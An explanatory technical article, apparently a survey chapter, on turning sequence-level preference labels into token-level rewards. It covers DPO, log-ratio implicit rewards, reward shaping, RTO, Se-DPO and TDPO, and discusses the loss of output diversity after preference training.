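# Deriving token-level rewards from sequence-level preferences for diverse generation

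## Preference pairs, token choices and the loss of variety

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before developers release a model as an assistant, they usually put it through preference training, in which people, or other models standing in for them, compare pairs of finished answers and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred kind of answer. Because these comparisons judge whole answers but the model chooses one token at a time, researchers have looked for ways to turn a judgement on a whole answer into a numerical reward for each token. Some use these token-level rewards to train generative flow networks (GFlowNets), models that sample each finished object in proportion to its reward. They hope to get many good answers from a model that would otherwise repeat one.

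### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two complete answers, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reproduces a pair in which a user asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. The rejected answer suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The chosen answer covers mayonnaise and mustard, but also includes an odd remark about mayonnaise as a weapon. The study estimated where readers looked and found that their attention concentrated on that remark, but the preference label applies to the entire answer.

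Labels of this kind are noisy. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the disagreement between raters at 37% in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. Any account of the labels has to allow for chance, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that

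$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a rater prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 brings that to 95%.

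The formula uses only the difference between the rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted preference, so preference pairs can never determine the absolute level of reward for that prompt. One of the main training methods, described below, depends on this property.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older procedure, developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to the preference pairs. They minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the dataset. This loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected answer higher.

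### Reward with a penalty

The next step is to train the language model itself. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, written $\pi$, which assigns a probability to each possible next token and so to each possible answer. If training only maximizes average reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This would happen even if the reward $r$ captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible answer, because any probability left on a lower-scoring answer would reduce the average.

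Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

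The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy writes. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on texts that the reference policy would rarely write. The KL strength $\beta$ sets how much a given departure from the reference policy must raise the average reward to be worthwhile.

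This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference policy gives an answer by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$. It then divides this product by $Z(x)$, the sum of such products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one.

The proof is short. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and put that into the objective. The reference policy drops out, and what remains is an identity that also appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

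$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the target distribution $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy, and maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to imitating it.

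Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that choosing the target and finding a training method that reaches it are separate decisions, and that a project can fail at either. A model may be narrow because its developers specified a narrow target, or because training failed to reach a broad one.

### Direct Preference Optimization

For a real vocabulary, computing $Z(x)$ exactly is out of the question, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round it. They took the expression for the reward in terms of policies, $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and substituted it into the Bradley–Terry model. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so both carry the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and since only the difference in reward counts, the term cancels. Fitting what is left to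 the data gives the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad u_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. The score $u_\theta$ acts as a reward for a whole answer. It is positive if $\pi_\theta$ is more likely than the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to write that answer, and negative if less likely. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score increases relative to the rejected one's. At the start $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both scores are zero and every pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training uses no separate reward model and samples no new answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty remains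 only implicitly, through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on a weight that is close to 1 when the policy scores the rejected answer far above the chosen one, and close to 0 when the reverse is true. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight. They also proved that the change of variables loses no generality, because under mild assumptions every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to some policy, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

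The DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. In a comparison of quality alone, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, reached 57% at its best setting.

### One label, hundreds of tokens

Up to this point an answer has counted as a single object. The model, however, builds it step by step, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set out the steps as a decision process. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token. Taking the action appends the token to the text, with no element of chance, and the process stops when the model emits a special token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of an answer is then the product of the probabilities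 of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Standard RLHF applies the learned reward $r(x,y)$, which reflects human judgement, only at the final token. Each earlier token receives just $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, a part of the KL penalty that measures how likely the token is in context under the reference model, not whether it helped the answer. The original derivation of DPO has no intermediate steps because it treats the whole answer as one choice.

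*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed pairs in which chosen answers average about 956 characters and rejected ones 940. At roughly four characters per English token, that is well over two hundred tokens per answer, and a binary label gives at most one bit of information about all of them. The credit assignment problem is to determine which tokens account for the label.

A single preference pair gives DPO little information about which tokens made the chosen answer better. The update multiplies the gradient of the answer's whole log-probability by one weight per pair, so every token in the chosen answer gets the same weight, including both the mayonnaise weapon and the useful suggestion of mustard. If the two answers open with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel exactly, and only the text after the answers diverge affects the update. A large dataset should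 partly correct for this, because a harmful phrase should appear more often in rejected answers than in chosen ones. How well this works is an empirical question, and it is least likely to work for rare phrases.

### The narrowing of answers

Preference training also tends to reduce the variety of what a model writes, which in extreme cases is called mode collapse. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through training. They found that the finished assistants kept just over a third of the base model's variety in meaning, but that supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, caused much of the loss. Collapse is not inevitable, however, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied on some datasets.

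This loss of variety occurs despite the KL penalty, although the DPO paper lists preventing mode collapse among the penalty's purposes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse in the sense that the closed-form optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference policy could write. The proof is correct, but that probability can be far too small for anyone ever to see the answer. The reward is in an exponent, so modest gaps in reward become enormous gaps in probability, as GX-Chen, Prakash, Guo and colleagues (2026) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, a lead of 1 in reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in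 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the maximisation of expected reward itself, which fits this arithmetic, since the penalty opposes that pressure only weakly when $\beta$ is small.

Whether the loss of variety matters depends on the task. Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best output, but they add that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the most probable text is often a poor one. The loss is easy to see in creative work. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions the early observation that ChatGPT seemed to have only a handful of jokes. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for very short stories about a doctor and a close relative, the stories repeatedly featured Dr. Amelia and her ailing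 father.

Users also differ in what they want and believe. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the rest split among three other policies. A model that gives the majority option 99% of the time misrepresents the respondents' views. In *GDPO*, Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024) raise the same worry about demographic groups that a narrow model leaves out.

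Losing variety also hurts search, in which a system makes many attempts at a hard problem and keeps one that passes a check. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates. A model that learns to use synthetic methods almost every time will probably fail on a problem that can only be solved with coordinates, even after many attempts.

### An example with four answers

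A toy case, small enough to solve by hand, contains both difficulties. Every answer has exactly two tokens. The first is a or b, the second is c or d, and the text then ends, so there are four possible answers. The reference policy picks each token with probability one half, which gives every answer a probability of 0.25. The exponentiated rewards $e^{r}$ are 4 for ac, 2 for ad, and 1 each for bc and bd. With $\beta = 1$ the closed-form solution needs only multiplication:

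| Answer | Reference probability | $e^{r}$ | Product | Target probability at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ad | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| bc | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| bd | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The products add up to $Z = 2$, and dividing by 2 gives the last column.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters prefer ac to bd with probability $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. A label on that pair doesn't show whether a or c deserves the credit. Further pairs help, but they also show that the credit due to c depends on the token before it. Raters prefer ac to ad with probability $2/3$, but they choose bc and bd equally often. Any sensible token-level reward therefore has to depend on the preceding text.

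A policy that maximised reward without a penalty would always write ac. The target at $\beta = 1$ writes it half the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponentiated rewards are raised to the tenth power, which makes ac 1,024 times as likely as ad. The target then gives ac 99.9% of the probability, even though one rater in three would prefer ad.

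## Reading token rewards off a model trained with DPO

A model trained with DPO implies a way to divide the credit between a and c in the four-answer example. Because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, DPO's score for a whole answer, $u_\theta$, is a sum over tokens:

$$u_\theta(x,y) = \sum_t \hat r_t, \qquad \hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

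The term $\hat r_t$ is the log-ratio reward, which is positive where training made a token more likely. Splitting a sum into these terms does not show how much credit each token deserves. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) gives the separate terms a meaning by rederiving DPO with a reward for every token.

### The derivation, token by token

Suppose that each token earns a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ that nobody observes, and that raters compare the totals of two answers under the Bradley–Terry model. Let the value $V^*(s)$ be the most that a policy can still achieve from the text $s$ onwards, counting the KL penalty. It is zero once the answer has ended. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the corresponding amount when the next token is $a$:

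$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

For the choice of a single token, the optimal policy has the same exponential form as the closed-form solution for whole answers, with $V^*$ as the normaliser:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

A language model already produces its next-token probabilities by exponentiating raw scores, called logits, and normalising them. The logits of any language model can therefore serve as $Q^*$ for some reward, which explains the paper's title. Taking logs of the policy and substituting the expression for $Q^*$ gives

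$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The log-ratio reward is the token's own reward plus the change in value it causes. Summing these rewards over an answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_0)$. The starting value $V^*(s_0)$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels as before and leaves the ordinary DPO loss. An existing DPO model and its reference policy are enough to compute token rewards, with no change to the training.

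In the running example with $\beta = 1$, the target distribution assigns probability 0.75 to $a$ as the first token and probability 2/3 to $c$ after $a$. The reference policy assigns probability 1/2 to every token.

| Token | Target probability | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|
| a at the start | 0.75 | ln 1.5 = 0.405 |
| b at the start | 0.25 | ln 0.5 = −0.693 |
| c after a | 0.667 | ln (4/3) = 0.288 |
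| d after a | 0.333 | ln (2/3) = −0.405 |
| c or d after b | 0.5 | 0 |

The token rewards for the answer ac sum to 0.693, which is the answer's reward (ln 4 = 1.386) minus the log normaliser (ln 2 = 0.693), as the derivation requires.

The values explain why a gets more reward than c. If the whole reward arrives at the end of the answer, $e^{V^*(s)}$ at $\beta = 1$ is the average of $e^{r}$ over the answers still possible, weighted by the reference policy. This average is 2 before any token, 3 after a, because only ac (4) and ad (2) remain, and 4 after ac. So a gets a reward of ln(3/2) and c gets ln(4/3). After b, both continuations are equally good and get zero reward, so an exact solution penalizes the mistake b but not the token that follows it. The same averages appear as flows in the balance conditions for GFlowNets.

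A token's log-ratio reward can never exceed $-\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, because no probability exceeds 1. If the reference policy already writes a token 99% of the time, the token's reward is at most $0.01\beta$, however much the answer depends on it. A reward of zero is above average. Weighted by the reference policy, the rewards at the first step average $0.5 \times 0.405 - 0.5 \times 0.693 = -0.144$, and this average is always negative once the policy has moved away from the reference, since it equals $-\beta$ times a KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues used this to explain why the chosen answers often become less likely during DPO. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen answers first, so the average reward on those answers has to fall.

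### What preferences leave open

Suppose we add 1 to the reward of a and subtract 1 from the reward of whatever token follows it. The rewards become 1.405 for a, −0.712 for c after a, and −1.405 for d after a, but the totals are still 0.693 for ac and 0 for ad. Comparisons of whole answers therefore can't distinguish the new token rewards from the old ones, however many pairs the dataset contains.

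This is an instance of potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the text so far, with $\Phi = 0$ at the end of an answer, and set

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

When summed over the answer, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the prompt. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that rewards related in this way have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues added that such rewards also imply the same preferences, and that every family of them includes one with the log-ratio form. DPO can therefore represent any token-level reward, but only up to shaping.

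The choice of $\Phi$ can reverse the order of two tokens' rewards. With $\Phi = -2$ after a and zero elsewhere, a gets a reward of −1.595, less than b's −0.693, although both answers that start with a are at least as good as those that start with b. Only the log-ratio allocation makes $e^{\hat r_t/\beta}$ average to 1 under the reference policy at every step, which follows from the trained probabilities adding up to 1. This normalisation is a reasonable convention, but it comes from the form of the policy and not from the raters.

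The convention also depends on $\beta$. With the same rewards and preferences but $\beta = 0.1$, the target gives both a and c a probability close to 1. Each token's reward is then about 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.069, so the credit is split evenly instead of 58 to 42 as at $\beta = 1$.

All this assumes that training has found the optimum with data on every kind of pair. Real datasets are sparse, so more than one policy can fit them. Suppose the dataset compares only ac with bd. A policy that writes a 80% of the time and chooses the next token at random fits the 0.8 preference exactly. So does a policy that starts with a or b at random, then writes c 80% of the time after a and d 20% of the time after b. The log-ratios assign all of ac's credit to a under the first policy and to c under the second. More pairs would resolve this ambiguity, but not the ambiguity due to shaping.

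### Which uses are safe

Methods that need only an answer's total reward still work. Summed log-ratio rewards can rank several answers to the same prompt, and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the gap between two such sums to choose training pairs. Totals for different prompts are not comparable, because a different normaliser is subtracted for each prompt.

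Shaping also doesn't change the optimum of reinforcement learning that maximises the sum of token rewards. It can change how fast a learner gets there, which is often the reason for using it. Search is also unaffected if it counts the value of the unfinished text along with the rewards so far. Rafailov and colleagues showed that such a search amounts to looking for the most probable text under the DPO policy. They tested this on 256 Reddit posts with beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once. Five beams raised the win rate of the summaries by 10 to 15%, with GPT-4 as judge. With more beams, the summaries grew very long and the win rate fell, which they attribute to over-optimising the learned reward.

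Scoring half-finished answers, comparing two tokens in one answer, and weighting tokens by the size of their reward all give results that depend on the choice of $\Phi$. These uses make sense only under the log-ratio convention, and only if the policy is close enough to optimal for $\hat r_t$ to track a real change in value, which training does not directly ensure. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes the problem for process reward models, which judge the intermediate steps of a solution: developers fit the log-ratio of complete answers to a label but then apply it to prefixes.

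### Locating errors

Rafailov and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that the convention picks out sensible tokens. They trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of 38 to 45 thousand and received an offer of 38 thousand. The researchers took a correct summary and planted two errors, changing the offer to 250 thousand and the entry-level position to a "management position". They coloured every token by its log-ratio reward. The wrong tokens stood out, including those in the second error, which came after the first, and the other tokens barely changed.

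This evidence is encouraging but qualitative, with no count of errors found and missed, and the researchers call for a larger study. Planted errors are also an easy test, since a reader knows where to look and the altered words clash with the rest of the post.

Code is a less favourable case. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) considers a correct and an incorrect program that differ only in one middle segment. The shared beginning cancels in the DPO loss, but the shared ending does not, because it follows different text in the two programs. Training therefore lowers the probability of correct code just because it comes after a bug. In the toy example, a DPO step on the pair ac and bd lowers the reward for d after b, although the exact solution gives that token a reward of zero. Other pairs have to raise it again. The paper therefore argues that DPO needs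 a lot of data before its token rewards become accurate. This is consistent with the Reddit demonstration, where the tokens after the first error kept reasonable values after training on a large dataset of short texts.

### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, put the signal to work in reinforcement learning, where its allocation should affect only the speed of learning. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a DPO model $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$. It then trains a fresh copy of the starting model with PPO, and gives each token the reward

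$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight (the paper writes it as another $\beta$). The last token also receives the score of a small, separately trained reward model, which keeps answers from becoming extremely long or short.

The toy example shows how token rewards help PPO. The answer *ad* has a total reward of zero, so a single reward at the end gives no reason to make it more or less likely. The token rewards are 0.405 for *a* and −0.405 for *d*, so one sample is enough to show that *a* was a good start and *d* a poor finish. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate such values, and the DPO model in effect provides a first estimate.

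Zhong and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of trials needed to find the best answer. With $A$ possible tokens and answers of length $H$, a learner given only whole-answer scores may need $A^H$ trials. Token scores reduce this to $A^{\min(\xi+1,H)}$ if the strong model that supplies them gives its best answer a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$. With two tokens, length three and $\xi = 1$, that means four trials instead of eight. The two kinds of score differ only by reward shaping, so they share an optimal policy even though they require different numbers of trials. The proof assumes that the token scores come from an already excellent model, and a poor allocation of the same totals across tokens would not give this reduction.

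The experiments started from Llama-3-8B and used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are benchmarks in which a judge model compares a system's answers with those of a fixed opponent. With corrections for length and style respectively, RTO scored 27.0 and 20.3, against 19.5 and 16.2 for ordinary PPO. It matched PPO's final level with about an eighth of the data. Because PPO used a different and larger reward model, that comparison mixes several changes, and the ablations are more informative:

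| Where the reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Every token (RTO) | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| End of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| End of the answer | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Every token, with the DPO total subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The first three rows have the same total reward and differ only in when it is given. In the last row, the total comes from the small reward model alone, and the log-ratios only shape it. That variant performs about as well as RTO, so most of the benefit comes from spreading the reward over the answer, which is the use of the log-ratios that non-uniqueness does not affect.

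The difference between RTO and the shaping-only variant matters more for diversity than the scores suggest. Ignoring the small reward model, RTO's target distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_{\text{dpo}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\lambda/\beta}$. If $\lambda = \beta$, this is the DPO model. If $\lambda = 2\beta$, the toy model's probability of writing ac rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Adding the log-ratios to the reward can therefore narrow a model that DPO has already narrowed. Subtracting their total at the end avoids this without clearly reducing quality.

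In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) apply the same formula to mathematical reasoning, without preference pairs. They train a policy on one fixed batch of solutions for far more steps than usual, until its probabilities drift and its entropy, the spread of its next-token choices, collapses. They then discard this policy but use its log-ratios to the starting policy as token-level signals to train a second model, which they keep close to the starting policy. The second model performs as well as the first or better, with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. How the reward is divided among tokens does matter here, because each token's value weights that token's update and later values cannot compensate for it.

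### Se-DPO

Zhong and colleagues take their token rewards from a finished DPO model. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, feed the rewards back into DPO while it is still running. Plain DPO adds up the log-ratio rewards with equal weight. Se-DPO (self-evolving token credit) multiplies each by a weight $w_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t^{(w)} \hat r_t^{(w)} - \sum_t w_t^{(l)} \hat r_t^{(l)}\Big),$$

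where the superscripts mark the chosen and the rejected answer. The weight corresponds to a separate KL strength $\beta_t = \beta / w_t$ for every token, so a heavily weighted token may move further from the reference policy. The correspondence is approximate. With a different $\beta_t$ at each step, the normalisers of the two answers no longer cancel, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

They choose the weights by a variance argument. Suppose $\hat r_t = r_t^* + \varepsilon_t$, a true token reward plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The weighted sum then has variance $\sum_t w_t^2\sigma_t^2$. Minimise this while holding the total signal $\sum_t w_t |r_t^*|$ fixed. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives $2 w_t \sigma_t^2 = \mu |r_t^*|$, with $\mu$ the same constant for all tokens, and hence

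$$w_t \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

Of two tokens with equally large rewards, one with four times the noise variance gets a quarter of the weight.

The algebra is right, but the constraint is open to question. The loss adds rewards with their signs, so the +0.405 and −0.405 in an answer like ad cancel, but under the constraint they contribute 0.81 of signal. Holding the sum of absolute values fixed therefore does not fix the expected margin between the two answers. Shaping can also change the weights. For ac, with equal noise, the log-ratio allocation gives weights of 1.17 and 0.83, while the shifted allocation from the earlier example gives 1.33 and 0.67. Zhao and colleagues say they claim no invariance here and adopt the log-ratio form as a convention.

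Neither the true reward nor its noise is observable, so Se-DPO uses $|\hat r_t|$ in place of the reward and the entropy of the reference policy at that position in place of the noise. This entropy correlates strongly (0.86) with how much $\hat r_t$ varied over the later part of training. A tiny network turns the two numbers into a weight, and the weights in each answer average 1. All weights stay at 1 for roughly the first 4% of steps. These additions lengthened training by about 7%.

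The reason to update the weights throughout training is that the important tokens change. In one run, Zhao and colleagues found that only 33.6% of the tokens in the top 20% by learned weight early in training were still in the top 20% at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This overstates the change in DPO's own signal, because the weights come from a small network that is itself still learning. For the log-ratio rewards, the overlap was 56%. The rankings settle as training goes on, and Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier complaints about noisy rewards, with large values on punctuation and line breaks, concerned an early stage of training. But this stability is weak evidence that the final ranking is correct, because a correlation with the final checkpoint has to reach 1 at that checkpoint, and the shrinking learning rate would stabilize the rankings anyway.

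The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 60,000 pairs of its own answers, which a reward model called ArmoRM had ranked:

| | DPO | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 40.8% | 50.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 38.2% | 47.4% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| MT-Bench win rate | 46.3% | 40.0% |
| Mean answer length on AlpacaEval 2 | 1,837 | 2,215 |

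Answers grew by a fifth, but most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 remains after correcting for length. The fall on MT-Bench, where a judge rates each answer out of ten, is harder to dismiss. The MT-Bench score also fell, from 8.0 to 7.4, when the labels came from another ranking model, PairRM, although the win rate rose. Zhao and colleagues trace the low average in that setting to reasoning (4.5), coding (4.6) and mathematics (3.9), while writing scored 9.6. They give no such breakdown for DPO, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from those three subjects. On two smaller models, trained by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, Se-DPO beat DPO by about 3 to 6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The MT-Bench score rose on one of these models and fell by a tenth of a point on the other.

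Freezing the weights at the end of the warm-up gave 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2, barely above DPO. This comparison favours Se-DPO because it freezes the weights when they are about as uninformed as possible. Using weights from a completed DPO run would have been a harder test of whether they need to change during training at all.

Zhao and colleagues report win rates, ratings, answer lengths and the behaviour of the weights, but they did not measure diversity, or how much repeated answers to one prompt differ. The method could reduce diversity where it matters most, because a smaller $\beta_t$ sharpens the distribution at the tokens that decide between answers. The method also tightens the penalty on the remaining tokens, so the net effect on diversity is unknown until someone measures it in samples from the model.

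### Do the rewards follow meaning or wording?

All these methods assume that the log-ratios reflect what raters liked, but they may instead reflect the incidental wording of the chosen answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO-style implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the answer. Both kinds can be trained from the same starting model with the same data and loss.

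Suppose a chosen answer begins with "Yes" where "Certainly" would have worked as well. Raising the probability of "Yes" takes probability away from the alternatives, and a likely alternative such as "Certainly" loses most. Raising the implicit reward for one wording can therefore lower it for the other. In an explicit reward model, tokens don't compete this way. Texts with the same meaning tend to have similar internal representations, so their scores rise together. Razin and colleagues derive this from the gradient updates of the two kinds of model, assuming for simplicity that the representations stay fixed.

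In their clearest experiment, which trained the whole network, the chosen answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed, with four handwritten versions of each. Both the explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit ones were about 2% accurate. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models were consistently ranking paraphrases of the rejected answers above paraphrases of the chosen ones. Training on only eight fixed sentences makes it unusually easy for a model to rely on wording, but the explicit models also held up better on paraphrased and translated answers after training on UltraFeedback.

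In defense of implicit rewards, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* argues that explicit reward models perform worse when the policy's answers drift away from the reward models' training data, while the implicit reward stays aligned with the policy. However, this argument is about agreement with the policy, whereas the paraphrase test concerns agreement with the raters. Razin and colleagues' own results give stronger support to implicit rewards, which did as well as explicit ones or better when the experiments moved from chat to mathematics and code.

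They also refute one common explanation of the weakness, that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers before it can judge them. They trained models to recognise routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models judged 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit ones, even though they could not produce a single valid route.

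Razin and colleagues tested scores for whole answers, not their allocation to tokens, but their results still cast doubt on the token rewards. The whole-answer score is the sum of the token rewards, so if the sum favours the wrong paraphrase, some of the token rewards must as well. RTO is partly protected because it adds an explicit reward model and, in the shaping-only variant, lets that model determine the total. A method that weights tokens by their log-ratios lacks this protection.

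Diverse generation requires a model to produce many good answers, including some that are not in the preference dataset. Many of these will say familiar things in unfamiliar words. A token reward that penalises such wording would steer a model trained on it back towards the phrasing of the preference pairs. No experiment described here tests whether this happens.

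## Scoring tokens by other signals

Log-ratio rewards take almost no extra compute once a DPO model exists, but they come from the same probabilities that preference training distorts. Several methods instead score tokens using the full next-token distribution at each position, a second model, the gradients, or a preference model defined for single positions. They all start from preferences between whole answers, which don't determine how much credit each token deserves, so each method needs a rule for dividing it. The methods differ in that rule, in how much compute it takes, and in how diverse the model's outputs remain.

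### A KL term at every position

During DPO, the policy drifts away from the reference policy much faster on rejected answers than on chosen ones. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this drift position by position:

$$D(x,y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

The reference policy comes first here, the reverse of the usual penalty. In this order the divergence becomes large when the policy abandons tokens that the reference considers likely, so it responds directly to lost variety. Their method, TDPO, puts the drift into the DPO loss:

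$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l) - \alpha\beta\,\big[D(x,y_l) - D(x,y_w)\big]\Big).$$

The first version has $\alpha = 1$. It limits drift on the rejected answer but encourages drift on the chosen one, whose term has the opposite sign. The second version therefore treats $D(x,y_w)$ as a constant when computing gradients and uses $\alpha = 0.5$.

TDPO is token-level only in a limited sense. It weights every token's log-ratio equally, and its added terms depend on the text before each position, not on the token the answer has there. The method therefore controls where the policy drifts but does not assign credit to individual tokens.

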